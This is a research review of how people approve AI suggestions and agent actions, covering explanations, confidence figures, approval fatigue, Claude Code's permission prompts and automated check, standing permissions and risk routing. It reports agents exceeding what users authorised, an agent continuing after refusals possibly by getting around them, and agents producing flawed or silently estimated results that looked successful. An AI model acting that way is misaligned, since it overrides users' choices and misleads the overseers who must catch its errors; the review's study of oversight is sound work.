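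In one study, 1,626 people judged reviews of beer or books or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the answer were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations didn't significantly raise accuracy on the other tasks either.

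Explanations of the AI's answers had opposite effects that don't show in the totals. On the beer reviews and the law questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did somewhat better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less.

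An argument for a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion is right, because a model can also write one for a wrong answer. An approver who can't test the argument may still count it as support. An explanation helps people tell right suggestions from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between how often they accept each. If it raises both rates equally, people approve more suggestions without getting better at judging them.

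Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most couldn't solve themselves, each with an AI's answer that was right half the time. Each condition had 25 participants. The rates for wrong answers below follow from their reported accuracy figures.

| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
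|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was right | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, since people who read the model's reasoning did equally well overall. They accepted more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, people who saw the reasoning would judge about 74% of answers correctly, compared with 67% for those who saw both sides. With so few participants, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The result supports two-sided arguments mainly where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

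Other recent experiments found that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making people's decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions already relied more on the accurate ones than on the inaccurate ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were no less persuasive when they argued for false answers to scientific reasoning questions than when they argued for true ones. When participants got outside feedback, the model's record with them affected how much it could persuade them, but most approvals get little such feedback.

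### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. Explanations therefore fail, they say, when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task, but reduce over-reliance if they make checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

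In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the path was highlighted, but not when it was written out as "left, up, right". People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

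In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can mark a mistake could withhold the suggestion instead. The ordinary highlighting is the better model for an approval screen, because it didn't require the software to detect the mistake. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, since a complete path proves which exit is right. A paragraph about undeclared income doesn't prove its claim, but a link that opens the bank statement at the two deposits, with their reference lines visible, would come closer to doing so.

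*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* fits this account. On visual puzzles, showing people the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. A separate experiment used law school admission questions, which people can check by reading. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, people who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%. The group with explanations accepted more of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 27.5% for the answer-only group. Explanations written by experts helped much less.

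That contrasts with what Bansal and colleagues found on the same kind of question, perhaps because newer models write explanations that are easier to test. But the size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had 20 people. People also still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

An explanation also has to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations contained little that people couldn't already see. It proposes testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed.

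### Faster checking and false confidence

A check that takes less effort can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. The standard screen lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a young visitor and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

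The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

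In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with links to the relevant steps. The average time to identify a wrong result fell from 271 to 230 seconds, a medium-sized effect (Hedges' *g* = −0.65), though the confidence interval included zero. Accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new screen than with the old one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

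The new screen put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's log listed as complete, even when the log was wrong. The ticks may have stopped people from looking further, though the study didn't test the ticks separately. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screen described the outcome without marking it as a success or failure, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the screen than with the log. This difference between the screens is a plausible reason why the two studies' results differed, but the tasks and participants also differed.

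Passed tests can have the same effect as green ticks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced defects. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed those that passed all the checks, while feeling highly confident. Many ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Time spent checking is therefore a poor measure of oversight unless the check could have exposed the error.

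### Confidence figures and calibration

A confidence figure is meant to help the approver decide which suggestions to check more closely. It can do this only if it is calibrated, meaning that suggestions marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Even then, the approver can't tell from the figure which of the suggestions marked 80% are wrong.

Confidence figures affect people's confidence in their decisions and their trust in the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, although the difference was only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale when no explanation was shown. The type of explanation had no effect on their confidence. Of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they used the AI's confidence, 27% had a threshold below which they were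 likely to distrust the AI, usually between 80% and 100%.

Showing an AI's confidence doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people accept high-confidence suggestions more often but didn't improve their decisions. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, so a low score was a cue to take over exactly where they were weakest. In another study the paper reviews, hedged wording lowered acceptance without raising accuracy. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the effect of confidence changed substantially with the quality of the explanation.

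Software may use an AI's probabilities better than people do. In the visual-puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw the AI's probability for every option were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same responses, taking the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the person's. The rule was right 69.5% of the time. They made this comparison afterwards, so it needs a fresh test.

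People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 AI answers using only the stated confidence, with feedback after each. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

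Li and Steyvers model how people interpret the figure as log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)). Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, *v* is the chance that the person thinks it is right, *b* is their general trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the figure. Feedback changes *b* and *w* after each answer. Before people had any experience of the AI, they trusted its low-confidence answers more than the stated figure implied. The average *b* was 0.60 and the average *w* 0.69, so a typical participant would treat a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 10% as about 29%.

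The experiment gave immediate feedback on every answer, which few offices can do. A benefits officer may never learn whether a suspended claimant was entitled to the money. It may also be unclear what an agent's confidence figure refers to. An agent could be 99% sure that it can deliver report.csv to the auditor without being sure that the user wanted the auditor to have it.

### Rules for designing the screen

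The evidence supports showing the person's instruction word for word beside the request. Hossain and colleagues added the instruction and the log to the screen together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But their monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it could compare actions with the instruction. Without that comparison, it caught only 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. An approver working from memory has a similar handicap. In the benefits office, the equivalent of the instruction is the rule on when staff may suspend a payment.

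Approval should apply to one exact action. The screen should take the file, recipient and amount from what the software is about to execute, since the agent's description may be wrong, and ask for approval again if any of them changes. This is harder for computer commands, which can do something other than what they appear to do. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a developer's catalogue of design decisions for agent software, recommends approving only commands that the software can interpret exactly, though Joshi's own product didn't yet meet that standard.

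The screen should also state what the action will cause, given what has already happened. The direct evidence for this is the uncertain 7.9-point difference, so it is more a reasonable default than an established result. The statement should describe the outcome and let the approver judge it. If the outcome depends on several files, a short sequence of steps may work better than one sentence.

People should be able to get to the evidence for every claim on the screen quickly. The maze experiments support this best, and the green ticks show the danger of claims that people can accept without opening anything. A tick should mean that the software has independently verified the requirement, not just that an agent has reported success.

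Finally, the screen should show when information is missing. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown", rather than "allowed" or "violation", when its records are incomplete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a question mark for requirements the agent couldn't confirm and a cross for those the evidence contradicted. The aquarium estimate would have been easier to catch if the screen had shown that the agent found no price. If the benefits office's screen showed "source of deposits not checked", the officer would know what to look for and might remember the phone call that nobody entered in the file.

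## How many approvals a person is asked for

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people spent a median of 33 seconds per request on the consequence screen. At that speed, ten requests a day take less than six minutes, but 200 take almost two hours. A screen that works well for ten requests may fail for 200, because few people will keep reading that carefully. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. Three effects contribute to it: people get used to a repeated prompt, they often miss things that rarely appear, and they run out of time.

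### Habituation, rare targets and time pressure

Habituation means responding less to something as it repeats. In a 2015 brain-imaging study of security warnings, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. But people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Firefox users clicked through about a third of connection warnings. One possible reason is that Firefox could remember an exception, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit.

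Rare targets are hard to find, even for someone who is trying. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a target. Karla Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in breast screening in 2013. Radiologists missed 30% of known cancers that the researchers had added to their normal work, where cancer is rare, but 12% in a session where half of the cases had cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in breast screening read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

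Time pressure limits what even an alert person can check. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about AI agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would test whether the code worked but read none of it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

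### Drug alerts and the habit of overriding them

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. A doctor who overrides the alert rejects the software's suggestion, whereas a tired programmer usually accepts the agent's. Both learn to click whatever lets them get on with their work. Fatigue therefore tends to make doctors rely too little on drug alerts and programmers rely too much on coding agents.

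*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) reports that doctors' override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and that overriding can become a habit that makes them miss true alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (December 2025) gives a range of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, based on older research.

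Even careful doctors can have a high override rate if most alerts don't matter. The same review describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode all 48 without reading them would be right in about 44 cases but would miss the four or so alerts that mattered.

An override can also be more reasonable when an alert is repeated. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts that a patient's genes may affect how they respond to common painkillers. Each additional alert made an override more likely. But many alerts concerned patients who had taken the drug before, and a doctor who knows that a patient tolerates a drug has good reason to continue it. The study suggests letting doctors "snooze" such an alert for about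 a year.

### What happens to code reviewers over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation among 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's work and 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

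Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the data better than justified trust, because people who had merely learned that the agents were good would have kept inspecting the agents' code as thoroughly as before.

The drop in comments is inconclusive, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong also has less to write. The agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation. But each reviewer gained experience as time passed, so the data can't cleanly separate the two effects.

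Permission requests seem to get less attention than code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can't replace close review of these requests, because an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

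Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may well be higher.

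### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest body of data on approval fatigue comes from Claude Code, which by default asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The difference between the two figures shows that the same users don't approve everything put in front of them. Neither figure measures how often people catch bad proposals, since most commands are harmless and people may reject a plan because they have changed their mind about what they want.

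To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, the company had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

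The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the check allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, a catch rate only 0.6 percentage points higher than with the check alone. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen, but they had only 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe, and no other work to do.

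The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects and wouldn't have lost anything if a file was deleted. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The decline within a session may not be due to fatigue, because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to justify making the automated check the default in place of permission prompts.

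Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favourable result, with the check missing 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions. In these, the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the check identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised. For instance, asking the agent to "clean up" a set of changes doesn't necessarily authorise it to overwrite the project's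 history. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such mistakes.

That article calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But many users wouldn't review actions carefully without the check, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts turned off.

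### Ways to ask less often

Each way of reducing the number of approvals also means that people check less of what the software does.

| Remedy | What the person still does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans | Judges the approach once | A look at steps the plan doesn't mention |
| Severity tiers | Deals mainly with high-risk requests | Attention to mistakes rated as minor |
| Standing permissions | Sets rules in advance | Judgement of the particular case |
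| Technical limits and undo | Reviews the result at the end | Some legitimate work, and protection against harm that can't be undone |
| Automated screening | Handles what the software can't resolve | Any human look at what it lets through |
| Sampling | Checks a few actions thoroughly afterwards | The chance to stop the others |

Reviewing a plan lets the user check whether the agent has understood the task. Misunderstanding is the main reason developers step in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. But a plan can't show a mistake the agent makes only when carrying it out. For example, the agent might plan to "update the settings", then overwrite the wrong file and never mention it.

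An agent can combine the two by asking for approval of its plan, then asking again only if it departs from that plan. Among developers who had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted it to pause when it left the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, when an early error may already have ruined the later steps. Asking again after a departure still depends on a person or software noticing it.

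### Severity tiers in hospital prescribing

Severity tiers reserve the most forceful interruptions for the most dangerous cases. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, an August 2026 study of one hospital, reports how often alerts at three levels stopped a prescription.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
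| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The differences probably depend on both how hard each level was to bypass and how seriously doctors took it. The reminders made up 42% of all alerts and stopped only 517 prescriptions. The hospital could have removed them with little effect on prescribing, and doctors would have had far fewer messages to dismiss. But a tier system depends on the judgement of the people who assign the levels, and pharmacists had put drugs prescribed for the wrong condition at this level, so such prescriptions usually went through.

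The other common remedies for drug alerts are making doctors justify overrides and having software learn which alerts each doctor ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the evidence for all of these remedies, including tiered alerts, comes from single-site studies. Software that learns from ignored alerts will also learn to hide important ones if a tired doctor has been ignoring them.

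### Standing permissions

With standing permissions, people decide once for a whole class of actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some participants were asked to approve or deny every action, while others were asked only about those an AI model referred to them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

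| | Every action | Automated screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions. They couldn't know that in advance, so choosing "ask" was reasonable, but it left them with the prompts that the rules were supposed to replace.

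The results also cast doubt on the idea that people automatically pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants and left out eight harmless ones, yet they blocked no more of the seven than people who got all 18 prompts. Eighteen may be too few to cause fatigue. Some participants may also have welcomed the unrequested actions, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and no real money or data was at stake. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

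A system can instead build standing permissions from what people have already approved. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may just reflect fatigue or a deadline. In Claude Code, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking them. Many of these rules allow every program in a language such as Python, and a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic therefore ignores such broad rules when the automated check is on.

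### Limits that make approval unnecessary

Some actions need no approval because the software can confine or undo them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In another 31, prompts showed users a command but didn't make clear what it would do to their files.

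YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and go back to an earlier state. On 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage to files, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked reasonable to the agent, but the user could still reject them. On 112 ordinary tasks, the system asked the user for 0.4 decisions per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about as often.

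YoloFS moves most of the review to the end, when the user can judge the actual changes together, but a long list of changes can be as tiring as a long series of prompts. Undo also can't reverse sending an email or revealing a password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads files in sensitive locations. It protects only files, so an agent with access to a remote database or a payment service needs separate limits there.

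### Automated screening and sampling

In automated screening, software approves routine actions and stops or refers the rest. Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit those in the current project without review, but sends riskier actions to an automated check. This check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might affect its decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

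Screening can also make rare targets more common among the items a person reviews. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that the check performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of dangerous commands and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. It would stop about eight dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. If those 48 went to a person, about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, and the person would have time to read them all. But nobody would review the roughly two dangerous commands that the check missed.

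One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The person couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or got around the refusal. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

Sampling can reveal some of what screening misses. A reviewer thoroughly examines a random selection of actions after the event instead of glancing at every one. If 1% of actions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong action, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Sampling can't prevent the harm, so it suits actions that someone can still correct. It also requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept or audited one.

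An organisation can also insert harmless test cases with known answers, as airport security does with images of fake weapons. This lets it measure what share of targets reviewers catch, and makes targets less rare, but gives reviewers even more items to check. The dangerous command in Anthropic's study was a test of this kind.

### Routing mammograms by risk

The best evidence for allocating human attention by risk comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

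In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Unlike Claude Code's check, the software never cleared a case by itself.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
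| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. Sensitivity is the share of the cancers in the table that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. In the report's terms, the catch rate rose by almost seven percentage points and the false rejection rate stayed the same. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. Sending every examination to a single reader would have cut reading by about half, so only a small minority of examinations can have needed two readers.

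The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did establish that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse on this measure. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested the routing and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

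A risk score also misses some of the cases that most need a second look. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the trial's version of the software to past mammograms from Norway. The software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of those found between screenings. Under the Swedish rule, one reader instead of two would have checked the other 55%, which two readers in Norway had already missed.

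A benefits office could copy the arrangement by having one officer review every suggestion and a second review the riskiest suspensions. The Swedish researchers were able to test their rule because they followed the women for two years and learned who developed cancer. But an office that never learns which suspensions were wrong can't tell whether it is using its score to send the right files to the second officer.

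## Who approves, with what skill, time and authority

Sending the riskiest suspensions to a second officer helps only if that officer can recognise a wrong one and stop it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention by competence and the authority to change the output. Working conditions also matter. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes reviewers who are allowed to disagree but lack the time or information to do so properly. An approver in the benefits office needs five things to change an outcome.

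| What the approver needs | How approval fails without it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge to recognise a bad suggestion | The officer doesn't know that a repaid loan isn't income, so suspension looks right |
| Information the system lacks | The officer knows the rule but never heard about the sister's loan |
| Time | The officer could phone the claimant and ask, but has 40 seconds per file |
| Power to refuse | The officer knows that suspension is wrong, but only a manager can cancel it |
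| No penalty for refusing | The officer can cancel it, but has to explain every cancellation to a supervisor |

If the file doesn't reveal the mistake, the officer needs all five. If each is present in 80% of such cases, independently of the others, all five are present in only 33% (0.8⁵). Perfect training would raise the first to 100%, but all five would still be present in only 41% of cases.

### Skill and delegation in a data-science task

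In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company who thought aloud while working with an AI agent. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a hiring assessment that gave applicants several days but no AI.

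The data didn't record who had left, as the written brief stated. When the researchers simply gave an agent the brief, it invented the missing label from other columns and then used the same columns to predict it. For example, an agent might count everyone with few meetings as a leaver, then "predict" leavers from their number of meetings. Such a model can reach over 90% accuracy without showing anything about who leaves.

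Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the participants who built them noticed. Seven of the nine novices with a model had the flaw in theirs, as did four of the six experts, so expertise gave little protection. But the only two participants who noticed or avoided the flaw were expert data scientists.

The researchers also rated how much of the work each participant kept. Those who delegated more completed more of the task (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match) but understood less of it (−0.73). Two designers submitted complete notebooks without realising that the label was missing, and couldn't explain how their models worked. A data scientist who answered every question about the work correctly had completed only an eighth of the task. Experts averaged 51% for understanding and novices 22%, but three of the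 eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time to review it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to submit invalid solutions, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Participants who left the implementation to the agent averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it themselves. The gap between participants with high and low understanding was similar in size and not statistically significant. Novices also delegated more than experts, and a study of 20 people can't separate the effect of delegating from that of lacking skill. The short time limit made careful work look less productive than it might over several days.

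An office would learn little by asking approvers how closely they supervise the software. Seven of the 12 novices said they usually kept more control than they did in the session, and none said they kept less, though the unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than the others'.

In a separate exercise, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Of these, 70% noticed that it wrongly left out people who hadn't adopted a certain tool, but none noticed that its text described a negative relationship when the correlation was −0.005, practically zero. To catch the second error, they had to compare the text with the numbers.

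### Experience and anchoring

People who know a subject well can still be influenced by the first number they see. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence. In the original 2006 study, by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, the professionals gave a shoplifter about five months after a low roll and about eight after a high one.

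An aid can even harm skilled people's performance more than other people's. Requarth also cites a 2013 study by Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 mammogram readers. With computer marks, the 44 less skilled readers found slightly more of the easy cancers. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult ones, with their sensitivity falling by 14.5 percentage points. They may have assumed that unmarked areas were healthy. The size of this effect is uncertain because the result rests on six people and 15 cancers.

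Data scientists were better at spotting a bad suggestion in the attrition task, but Requarth warns that this skill doesn't help people notice when an AI has shifted their view of the whole problem. Knowing about AI also doesn't replace knowing the subject. In another study Requarth describes, people who knew more about AI were more confident about their answers to law school admission questions but judged their own performance less accurately.

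### Bainbridge's argument about losing skill

Approvers may lose their skills over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice that supervisors depend on. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the process and take over when something went wrong. Operators who rarely run a process by hand become slower and less accurate at it, and they forget how it behaves. But taking over in unusual conditions demands more skill than routine work. Bainbridge therefore concluded that operators of automated plants might need more training than before.

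She also saw a problem that practice can't solve. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, so the loss of skill might become obvious only when a new generation replaced them.

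### Endoscopists before and after AI

Colonoscopy can help test the argument because some AI systems mark suspected polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the result a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

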